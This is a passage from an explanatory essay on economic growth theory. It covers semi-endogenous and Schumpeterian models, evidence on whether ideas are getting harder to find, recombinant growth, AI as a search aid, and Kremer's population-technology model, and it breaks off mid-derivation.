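*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) checked this prediction against data from four countries. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. Over the same decades, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it declined in France and Japan.

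Growth in income per person had been just as unresponsive over a longer period. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Annual growth varies so much that statistical tests can't rule out a doubling of the average rate between the decades before 1929 and those after 1950, but a fivefold rise would be unmistakable.

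One could object that ideas cross borders, so that French growth depends on American research as well as French. Adding the countries together doesn't help, because the number of researchers rose in all of them. Perhaps some other force slowed growth by just enough to hide the effect of the extra researchers. But research effort had grown exponentially, so the opposing force would have had to grow exponentially too, and Jones found it hard to think of one. (The AK model failed a similar test, because in rich countries a permanent rise in investment raised growth for eight to ten years at most.)

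### The growth rate that harder ideas allow

In a second paper that year, Jones (1995) kept most of Romer's model and changed the exponent on A. Firms still pay for research in the hope of profit, but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires a growing research effort. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

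The formula for that rate takes a few lines. Dividing the ideas production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ L^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Let n now stand for the growth rate of research effort. Then L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg, so λn = βg, and

g = λn/β

Technology's steady growth rate is r, the returns to research effort, multiplied by n, the growth rate of research effort. Since r equals λ/β, a λ of 1, a β of 3.1 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year give technology growth of about 1.3 percent a year. These numbers are realistic for the United States. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), by Fernald and Jones, put the growth of research effort at 4.2 percent a year and the resulting technology growth at 1.61 percent, which makes r about 0.38.

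An economy that starts at a different growth rate moves towards this rate. If technology is growing by 2 percent a year, A^β grows by 6.2 percent while research effort grows by only 4 percent, so the growth rate falls. If technology is growing by 1 percent, A^β grows by 3.1 percent, which is slower than research effort, so the growth rate rises. How long the adjustment takes depends heavily on β. Jones calculated that an economy takes 14 years to get halfway from 2 percent growth to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2.

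If research effort stops growing, exponential progress stops as well. The equation then has the solution

A = A₀ (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of technology at the start. For large t this is a power of time, roughly the cube root when β is 3.1. Take the economy growing at 1.3 percent and freeze the number of its researchers. After 25 years its growth rate has halved. After a century it is about a quarter of a percent, and technology stands at 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times if the number of researchers had kept rising.

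If the research staff grows for reasons outside the loop, almost any law of diminishing returns produces steady growth, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that steady growth needs a finely tuned law. In the table, λ is 1 and research effort is assumed to grow by 4 percent a year.

| β | Steady growth of technology | Extra effort needed to keep up the pace after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 percent a year | 1.15 times as much |
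| 1 | 4 percent | 2 times |
| 3.1 | 1.3 percent | 8.6 times |
| 6 | 0.7 percent | 64 times |

Growth is exponential in every row, and β affects its rate but doesn't have to take one exact value. The model breaks down only if β is zero or negative, because a growing number of researchers then makes growth accelerate without limit. Policy has much less power over long-run growth in this model. A subsidy that moves more people into research speeds up growth for a while and leaves the country permanently richer, but it doesn't change λ, β or long-run population growth, so the long-run growth rate stays the same. Higher saving has a similar effect in Solow's model.

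### Has the fine-tuning only moved?

Other growth theorists objected that the model still contains a finely tuned equation. For research effort to grow exponentially, population must follow dN/dt = nN, where the exponent on N is exactly 1. Jones had criticised Romer for assuming that new ideas arrive in strict proportion to existing ones, but his own model makes the same assumption about people.

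Jones gave two answers. First, population growth is a historical fact, so a theorist can take it as given and ask what follows for income. Second, there is a physical reason for population to grow in proportion to its size. People reproduce, as cells do when a colony of bacteria doubles again and again, while machines and ideas don't copy themselves in this way.

This is a good argument for the exponent. It doesn't show that n will stay the same, and population growth in high- and middle-income countries has been slowing since at least 1965. But an error in n matters much less than an error in the exponent on A. If people have somewhat fewer children, the growth rate of technology gradually falls in proportion, whereas in Romer's model a slightly wrong exponent eventually sends growth to zero or to infinity.

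American research effort grew about four times as fast as the workforce, which is a harder problem for the reply. Most of the increase came from moving a larger share of workers into research, a shift that is unrelated to reproduction and must end at some point.

Better researchers might take the place of more researchers. In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, people who spend a constant fraction of their time learning become more skilled by a constant percentage, generation after generation. Jones pointed out that this needs the same kind of knife-edge assumption. A student whose parents have twice the skill of a classmate's parents would have to learn twice as much per hour. He saw essentially no evidence for that, and it would mean that countries with more schooling grow faster forever. If each year of education instead makes a researcher about 5 percent more productive, twenty years of it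 produce a much better researcher, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no better than its parents.

### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

All this depends on β being above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this using chipmakers' accounts, which show whether Moore's Law needed growing effort, and data on crops, medicines, firms and the whole economy.

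Their measure, research productivity, is the percentage growth of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it spent some of the money on microscopes. If λ is 1 and β is zero, research productivity should stay constant however many researchers there are. If β is positive, it should fall as technology advances.

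The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s into the 2010s, which is a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning. Research effort therefore grew by roughly 7 percent a year, and dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

For the whole economy, technology is measured by total factor productivity (TFP), and research effort by US investment in research, software and other intellectual property. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* accepts that this effort rose about twentyfold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, though it disputes the conclusion that ideas have become harder to find. From these trends, Jones puts β at roughly 3.

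As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so the graduate wages used to measure research effort may understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with wages that grow 1 percent a year faster. Research effort then rises less, but most of the results still hold.

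| Technology | Years | Change in research productivity, percent a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1 | 2.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | −8.9 | 6.4 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2 | 3.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
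| Sales of publicly traded firms | three decades | −10.1 | 1.0 |

Cotton is an exception to the claim in the 2020 paper's abstract that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". If work on pests and weeds is counted as cotton research, that research became more productive over time.

In medicine, the simplest measure of output is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. That number shows very little trend, while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity here as new drugs per unit of effort, an easier standard to meet than percentage growth per unit of effort. Productivity still fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level. Counting drugs gives minor and major compounds equal weight, so they also looked at deaths from cancer and heart disease,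 with the number of scientific papers on each disease as the measure of effort, and found declining productivity there too.

In the table, β is far lower for chips than for the whole economy, even though research productivity fell faster in chips, because chip technology improved much more in the meantime. Chip density doubled more than twenty times, and each doubling raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 15 percent. The economy's TFP grew much less, and each doubling multiplied the necessary effort by six to nine. In Yudkowsky's upload scenario, growth would still be hyperbolic with a β of 0.2 and would fade with a β of 3. The β for AI software has to be estimated separately.

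β also depends on how progress is measured. If doubling a chip's density makes it only a little more useful, measuring progress by usefulness gives a higher β from the same history. Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.3 for the semiconductor industry's TFP, so the choice of measure makes little difference there. Still, a β for bushels of corn per acre and a β for TFP don't measure quite the same thing. The estimates also depend on setting λ to 1. Under steady growth, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.5 with a β half as large would fit equally well.

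### Are ideas the thing that got harder?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The question is fair for chips, since a researcher in the 2010s added tens of thousands of times as many transistors as one in 1971, and it seems odd to call that a decline. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is here, absolute gains per researcher rise while percentage gains fall. But with a β near 3, as in the whole economy, the absolute gains shrink too. Living standards also grow in percentages, so the percentage is the relevant number for a theory of steady growth.

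Another objection is that the gap between research and growth has many possible causes. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without speeding up. Diminishing returns could explain that, but so could a fault in the car. More paperwork for scientists, or less talented recruits, would also lower measured research productivity. The wage adjustment accounts for less talented recruits, at least roughly. Nintil points to a later study by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and also found that progress requires increasing research effort, which makes a purely American cause less likely. There is also evidence of a mechanism for diminishing returns. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they produce their first invention and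 work in larger teams.

The most detailed challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), who matched patents from 1977 to 2021 to census records of American firms. Their data show the familiar divergence, in which research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth.

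Neither link had weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, and so did patents that other inventors cited or that broke with earlier technology. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly traded firms, which much earlier work relied on, but those firms' share of American patents had dropped from 63 to 55 percent. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20 percent in the late 1970s and by nearly 40 percent in the 2010s. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The part of growth that is common to all patenting firms, and that their own patents and hiring don't explain, did decline, mostly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less than they used to from one another's ideas.

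Asterisk, summarising an earlier version of that work, blames markets. It cites evidence that individual firms have become more productive at much the same rate as before, while the less productive ones have gained market share. It also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and takes this as a sign that good inventions earn less than they should. But the value would also fall if the inventions were smaller, so this fact is consistent with both explanations.

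What the patent data imply for β depends on what a patent represents. Suppose each one adds a fixed amount to A. With λ at 1, patents per researcher are then

(dA/dt)/L = δ A^(1−β)

which rises for any β below 1. More patents per dollar would therefore be compatible with ideas getting harder to find in percentage terms, though not with a β of 3. Suppose instead that each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage. Steady patents per researcher would then mean that β is zero, as Romer assumed, but growth should have climbed along with the number of patents, and something else must have held it down. Fort and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, noting that their estimates predict a larger flow of patents from more research and don't guarantee a faster growth rate.

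Markets also weakened too late to explain the whole gap. Fort and colleagues find that the unexplained part of growth declined mainly after 2002, but the number of American researchers had already risen fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s without raising growth. The case for a β above zero therefore looks strong, though the case for a β of 3 is weaker because that figure comes from attributing every shortfall in TFP to the difficulty of finding ideas.

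### Where American growth came from

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones estimated that population growth accounts for about a sixth of US growth in income per person since the 1950s. That is less than one might expect if long-run growth is proportional to population growth. Income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over this period, which Jones divided as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
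|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Growing workforce | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Capital is missing because it grew in line with output. The schooling figure reflects nearly one extra year of education per decade, with each year raising productivity by about 5 percent. The share of Americans with jobs rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women started working. "Better use of talent" is largely an estimate of what the economy gained when employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans, and Jones presents the estimate as rough.

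That leaves 1 percentage point for new ideas, which he split by assuming that r is one third. With the workforce growing by 1 percent a year, its growth contributes a third of a point, and he attributed the rest to a rising share of workers in research. If r were one half, the two would contribute equally. We can't determine the split from data on research, because the data probably leave out a lot, such as the work of starting a new kind of company.

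Nearly everything in the table except the growing workforce has an upper limit. Jones (2002) reports that less than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940 and more than 80 percent had by 1993. That share cannot rise by as much again, and levels of schooling among young people have been flat since the 1990s. The share of workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, but it started at about a quarter of one percent, so it could keep rising for a long time.

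Once the temporary sources run out, growth falls to 0.3 percent a year, and income per person takes about 230 years to double instead of 35. The decline would be gradual. If β is 3 and the share of workers in research stopped rising today, the growth of ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent to its long-run rate of a third of a percent.

The accounting also leaves the steadiness of American growth partly unexplained. The model produces a constant rate once research effort has grown steadily for long enough, but according to Jones, schooling, employment and a rising share of researchers have kept the United States above its long-run rate for decades. Nothing in the model makes these sources add up to the same 2 percent every decade. A positive β removes the need for a finely tuned law of ideas, but steady growth still requires some luck in the timing of the other sources.

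Some of the slowdown may already have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. If permanent, this 38 percent drop in the growth rate would reduce long-run growth by the same proportion under the formula g = λn/β. When China and Russia are included with the rich countries, the rate falls only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, although some Chinese research has gone into catching up with existing technology.

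Jones also sees ways growth could hold up. Fewer than 10 million of the world's 7 billion or more people do research. If development in China, India and elsewhere multiplied the number of researchers by seven, income per person would eventually be about 1.9 times as high, assuming r is one third. Women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and by one estimate, removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Automating research could do more, since the number of machines doesn't depend on birth rates.

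### Falling populations

Without such changes, a shrinking population eventually brings progress to a halt. If research effort falls by a fraction η every year, Jones shows that technology approaches a ceiling of

A₀ (1 + β g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year, technology can't grow beyond a ceiling, because the total amount of future research is finite. With a decline of 1 percent a year, that total equals 100 years of research at today's level. If technology now grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, technology never exceeds about 1.6 times its present level. Under Romer's assumption that β is zero, the ceiling is about 2.7 times the present level.

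A population stays constant in the long run if women have slightly more than two children each on average. In 2015–2020 the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.8 in the United States and 2.5 worldwide. The difference between an average of 2.2 and one of 1.9 is small for a family, but in the model living standards grow forever at 2.2 and stagnate at 1.9. Jones calls the second outcome, in which the population also dwindles, the "Empty Planet".

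## Steady growth from research spread over more products

Jones's model explains why growth held steady while the number of researchers rose, but it implies that growth fades once that number stops rising. Around 1998, several economists, including Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, proposed a different explanation. A larger economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets as much research as before and improves at the same speed. Economists call these models second-wave or Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which new products drive out old ones.

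Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied merchant ships in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in several ways at about the same time. For example, a book from 1901 listed 20 ways to do the job of the linkage that guided the piston rod in James Watt's steam engine. Users benefit from having more choice, but continuing to improve all 20 designs requires paying for 20 lines of research.

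### Where population cancels out

Let N be the population, s the share of people who do research, and B the number of products. Research effort L is then sN. Suppose Romer's equation holds for each product separately, with λ at 1 and β at zero. The quality of each product grows at the rate

g = δ L/B = δ s N/B

If the number of products, B, is proportional to population, N, then population cancels out of the growth rate. With units chosen so that B = N, the growth rate is δs. An economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products has ten researchers on each product. If its population doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, so each product still has ten researchers.

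People also gain from variety itself. Write v for the percentage by which income per person rises when there are 1 percent more products, and n for population growth. Income per person then grows at

δs + vn

Unlike in semi-endogenous models, growth continues at δs even if the population stays constant, and a country raises its growth rate permanently by moving a larger share of its people into research.

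Young's model explains why the number of products grows in proportion to population. Before a firm can sell a product, it has to hire a team to improve it, and a larger improvement takes a larger team. If the population doubles, sales of each product double at first, and the extra profit attracts new firms until each firm again only just covers its costs. By then there are twice as many products. Opening trade between two equal countries has the same effect. Their growth rates don't change, but income in both rises once, by 26 percent if the elasticity of substitution between products is 4 (a product that becomes 1 percent more expensive than the others loses about 4 percent of its sales to them).

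In Young's version, research subsidies raise growth less reliably than the formula δs suggests. If the government refunds a fixed share of every firm's research costs, more firms enter and the number of products rises, but no product improves faster. To raise growth, the subsidy has to increase with the size of the improvement.

### Does the number of products match the population?

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that the cancellation needs an exact exponent. If B = N^κ, the growth rate of quality is

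g = δ s N^(1−κ)

If κ is below 1, the number of products grows more slowly than the population, so research per product rises and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If κ is above 1, research per product dwindles, and long-run growth comes only from the variety term, which is proportional to population growth. Romer's model requires one exponent to take an exact value, while the second-wave models require two, κ = 1 and β = 0. Jones also noted that three of the papers had "growth without scale effects" in their titles, although a larger population still raises the level of income in all of them.

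If κ is close to but not exactly 1, the growth rate changes slowly. For example, if κ is 0.9 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, growth that starts at 2 percent reaches only about 2.2 percent after a century. So the models could describe a few generations well even if κ is not exactly 1. They are less reliable for an economy whose research effort grows a thousandfold, because the same κ would then double the growth rate.

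Defenders can also give an economic reason for a κ of 1. Jones showed that it follows if inventing a new product takes a fixed amount of labour and existing products neither help nor hinder the work. Young called the exact cancellation a "knife-edge case" but thought it no more extreme than the alternatives, because extra variety could also weaken firms' incentive to improve quality and so make larger economies grow more slowly.

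There is also some evidence for the proportions. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Laincz and Peretto, which found that the number of American firms rises with population and that the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable, though firms are not the same as products. But the share of American workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so if the number of firms kept pace with population, research workers per firm should have tripled too. The two findings are consistent only if they cover different years or count different people. Under the formula δs, growth should also have tripled, but it did not.

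### Old products run out of improvements

The value assumed for the other exponent looked less plausible after Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls within individual technologies and firms. A team of constant size working on one product does not seem to keep improving it at a constant percentage rate.

Aghion and colleagues accept this and rely on turnover instead. In their model, existing firms improve a product until they run out of ideas for it, and new firms bring in products that still have room for improvement. Camera makers refined film cameras for decades. When little was left to improve, the digital camera opened up new work on sensors and image processing. β can then be high for every product while the economy grows at a constant rate.

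They fitted the model to American data on business sites, treating each site as one product. Each year, about 23 percent of the products that can still be improved become impossible to improve further. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 2 percent, of which 0.33 percentage points come from variety and 1.67 from quality. If population growth falls to zero, income growth falls only to 1.78 percent, whereas in Jones's model it would eventually fall to zero.

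The result depends on the starting quality of new products. Aghion and colleagues assume that a new product begins at a fixed fraction of the average quality of existing ones, 87 percent in their calibration, so the starting quality of each generation rises in proportion to past progress. They acknowledge that without this assumption the model becomes semi-endogenous again. They cite evidence that newer groups of American factories start out more productive than older groups did, which supports the claim that starting quality rises, but not that it rises in exact proportion to the average. Romer's β of zero is still in the model, but it now applies to inventing new products instead of improving old ones.

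### Trammell's problem of excess variety

If spreading researchers over many products keeps growth slow, concentrating them on fewer products should speed it up. In *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, found that this reasoning leads to an absurd consequence in almost all second-wave models.

The simplest second-wave model shows the problem. Suppose quality grows by 1.67 percent a year and v is one third. Halving the number of products and moving the researchers to those that remain lowers income by 21 percent because people have less choice, but quality then improves by 3.33 percent a year, which makes up the loss in 14 years. A second halving lowers income by another 21 percent and doubles the growth rate of quality again, so recovery takes seven years. After a third, it takes three and a half. Infinitely many halvings would fit into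 28 years, and income would reach infinity at the end of them, or sooner if the halvings came faster.

Real products come in whole numbers, and researchers can't switch fields overnight, but even a modest version would bring enormous gains. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of the early modern period would be worth as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of income. Any country or large firm could have tried a modest version, and it seems unlikely that everyone has overlooked it.

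Young's original model avoids the problem because research on a single product has steeply diminishing returns. The cost of an improvement rises exponentially with its size, so doubling a product's research team adds only a fixed amount to the improvement. Aghion and colleagues cap how fast any product can improve, a limit they credit Trammell and Jones with showing was needed. But *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls such steeply diminishing returns empirically questionable. Assuming them also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since extra researchers then can't speed up growth however they are distributed.

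Earlier second-wave work used the spread of research over more products to explain why growth had not accelerated. Trammell's argument also leads to two forecasts for automation, depending on how one removes the absurdity.

Suppose first that no team, however large, can improve a product faster than some maximum rate. Robots that do all the work, including building more robots, would still make growth accelerate, because they would become more efficient at copying themselves. But their copying speed would rise only exponentially. If the maximum were 2 percent a year, the growth rate would double about every 35 years. It would rise without limit but would not become infinite at a finite date, whereas semi-endogenous models predict hyperbolic growth once enough of the work is automated.

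Alternatively, the models may be right and the world has wasted most of its research. Inventors each need a product of their own to earn a profit, so they keep producing variants of things that already exist. In that case, automated researchers who could coordinate without this profit incentive would bring hyperbolic growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of earlier generations. Trammell considers this much less plausible. He thinks progress per unit of research effort has long been declining mostly because new ideas have become harder to find.

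### More combinations than anyone can test

Researchers may also have too many ideas to follow up. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the varieties an agricultural research station breeds by crossing plants. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs. If every pair yielded a new idea, the 20 would become 210, then about 22,000, then 241 million. No economy has grown like that. In Weitzman's model, growth is slower because people have to spend resources to find out which combinations work.

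Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model compactly. If R is spending on research and Φ the expected cost of one useful idea, then

dA/dt = R/Φ

While combinations are scarce, researchers spend a lot on each one, with diminishing returns. As combinations become abundant, researchers can spend less on each, and Φ falls towards a fixed minimum. From then on, the number of new ideas is proportional to spending and no longer depends on the number of possible combinations.

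In the ideas production function, this corresponds to λ and β both equal to 1, with research effort measured in money. A larger stock of ideas helps research only by raising output, a constant share of which goes back into research. The exponent 1 + λ − β is then exactly 1, so growth is exponential even with a constant population. Ideas and capital together have the role that capital has in the AK model, and steady growth depends on the same knife-edge condition.

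Growth in this model again depends on population size. Tsur and Zemel keep the labour force constant, but in their worked example, with capital's exponent at one third, doubling the labour force raises the long-run return on investment by 59 percent, and growth rises too. A growing population would make growth accelerate. Weitzman's model therefore explains why an explosion of possibilities need not make output explode, but not why growth stayed steady in the twentieth century while research effort rose many times over.

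In Weitzman's model, the combinations play no part in the growth rate. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found this disappointing and built a model in which they do. With m ingredients there are 2^m possible recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out, but most recipes are useless. If very good recipes are so rare that the quality of the best one rises only with the logarithm of the number tested, then the best recipe improves only as fast as researchers add ingredients, because the logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m. For m to grow exponentially, the number of researchers has to grow too, so the model is semi-endogenous again.

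### AI as an aid to search

If the difficulty lies in finding the good combinations, a machine that predicts them could help a great deal. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model of this. A researcher can draw on only part of what is known, A^(1−β) ideas out of A. With β at 0.5, that is 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. These form Z = 2^(A^(1−β)) combinations, and the number of discoveries per researcher is proportional to

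(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ measures how well researchers can search the combinations. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to A^(1−β), and the ordinary ideas production function returns.

AI can affect growth through two parameters, β and θ. Tools that find relevant papers let each researcher draw on more of what is known, which lowers β and permanently raises the growth rate λn/β. Tools that predict which combinations will work, such as software that screens molecules for possible drugs, raise θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any such tool, so that θ falls back towards zero. Growth speeds up for a time and then returns to its old rate. If θ instead stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without limit.

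They made that assumption because a constant θ is hard to believe. With 100 ideas to draw on, a researcher makes about nine times as many discoveries when θ is 0.05 as when it is zero. With 1,000 ideas, the ratio is about 30 trillion. But the model contains no evidence on how quickly θ falls, which determines how long the speed-up lasts. It also leaves out the cost of testing, which limits growth in Weitzman's model. Software can rank a million molecules, but someone still has to make the best ones and test them on patients.

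### A tenfold rise in research effort

The models are easiest to compare if research effort suddenly becomes ten times as large and then grows at its old rate. In the table, technology grows by 1 percent a year before the jump and λ is 1. In the semi-endogenous row, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3 percent a year before and after the jump.

| Model | Growth just after the rise | Long-run result |
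|---|---|---|
| Romer | 10 percent a year | 10 percent a year |
| Semi-endogenous | 10 percent, down to 3 percent after ten years | 1 percent a year, technology 2.2 times as high |
| Second-wave, ten times as many people | 1 percent, plus a burst of new products | 1 percent a year, income 2.2 times as high |
| Second-wave, ten times the share of people in research | 10 percent | 10 percent a year |
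| Weitzman, ten times the share of output spent on research | 10 percent, then falling | 4.6 percent a year |

Agrawal and colleagues' model gives the semi-endogenous result if θ has fallen to zero. The two figures of 2.2 match partly by coincidence, since one comes from an r of one third and the other from a v of one third. If β is 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, chip technology would end up 100,000 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

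In second-wave models, the effect of extra research on growth depends on where the research comes from. A larger population brings more products as well as more researchers, so research per product does not rise. In Jones's simplified version, moving a larger share of people into research leaves the number of products unchanged, so each product gets more research and growth rises. In Young's model, however, a subsidy that draws more people into research adds products and leaves growth at 1 percent. Automated researchers would add research without adding customers, so their effect on growth in these models depends on whether firms use them to improve existing products or to launch new ones.

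### What the data can tell apart

Nobody has tested these theories by experiment, so economists compare countries and decades. A common approach adds the number of products to the ideas production function and estimates the exponents. Second-wave models predict that growth follows research per product and that β is zero, while the semi-endogenous account predicts that the number of products makes no difference and that β is positive.

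Most of these tests favour the second-wave models. *Semi-Endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, which uses a century of data from OECD countries, found that the evidence was consistent with them but not with the semi-endogenous models. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* lists six more studies of whole economies that also favour the second-wave models. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* found mixed results. Second-wave models did better for a group of countries and for South African manufacturing, while the semi-endogenous model did better for OECD manufacturing.

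The evidence for the second-wave models is weaker than the number of supporting studies suggests. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed the tests and found much support for these models, but also limitations in every test, including the use of patents to measure ideas. Researchers also need a proxy for the number of products in an economy, because no direct count exists.

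Slow adjustment makes the problem worse. Aghion and colleagues say it has kept the dispute going since the 1990s, because a policy that raises the level of income over several decades looks much like one that raises growth permanently. The evidence from single technologies counts against the simple second-wave models, in which a constant team improves a product at a constant rate, but it can't rule out a version with turnover. Testing that version would require measuring whether new products start higher in full proportion to past progress.

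If research effort stopped growing, the effect on economic growth would be more informative. With a β near 3, economic growth would halve within a few decades, while in Aghion and colleagues' model it would hardly change. Population trends may eventually cause research effort to stop growing, unless research is automated first.

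## Why growth accelerated for millennia and then settled

The theories so far were meant to explain about 150 years of steady growth. Over longer periods, growth has not been steady. Between AD 1 and 1600, the world's population doubled about once every 950 years. In the 1960s, it was growing fast enough to double in 34 years. Income per person hardly rose for most of history, then began to grow much faster too.

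According to one account, the loops already described explain both the acceleration and its end. Growth accelerated while better technology led to a larger population, and it settled once higher incomes no longer led people to have more children.

### Kremer's million years of population

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that people raise more children whenever they have more than they need to live on, so better technology leads to a larger population but leaves each person about as poor as before. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more inventors. Ideas are nonrival, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Together, these ideas imply that a population's growth rate should rise in proportion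 to its size.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates going back a million years.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth, percent a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003 | 230,000 years |
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0005 | 145,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million | 0.04 | 1,850 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.07 | 950 years |
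| 1600–1800 | 545 million | 0.25 | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.6 | 120 years |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0 | 67 years |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9 | 37 years |

In a simple regression, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted growth rate for 1960, when there were 3 billion people, is 1.6 percent, and the actual rate was 2.0 percent. If technology had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, growth would have been the same at every population size.

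Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the argument. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better land or technology had denser populations but not significantly richer ones.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Many theories can explain why two quantities both rise over time, so Kremer looked for regions with separate histories to compare. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges that had joined several parts of the world. The people in these regions started with similar technology and had almost no contact with each other until about 1500. Regions with more land would have had more people, and so more inventors.

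| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

In Kremer's ranking, regions with more land had more advanced technology in 1500. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower and no longer knew how to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

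That evidence is suggestive, but it consists of only four observations, and larger landmasses also have more plants and animals worth domesticating. The model predicts the order of the population densities better than their sizes. When Kremer set its one free parameter to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate. The parameter value was also about six times what the population history implied. Kremer attributed some of the gap to poor estimates for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality, but acknowledged that the model might be too simple.

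### When the loop accelerates

The ideas production function shows how strong the link from technology to people has to be. Let T be the amount of land, which is fixed, and γ the percentage by which output rises with 1 percent more land. Leaving out capital,

Y = A N^(1−γ) T^γ

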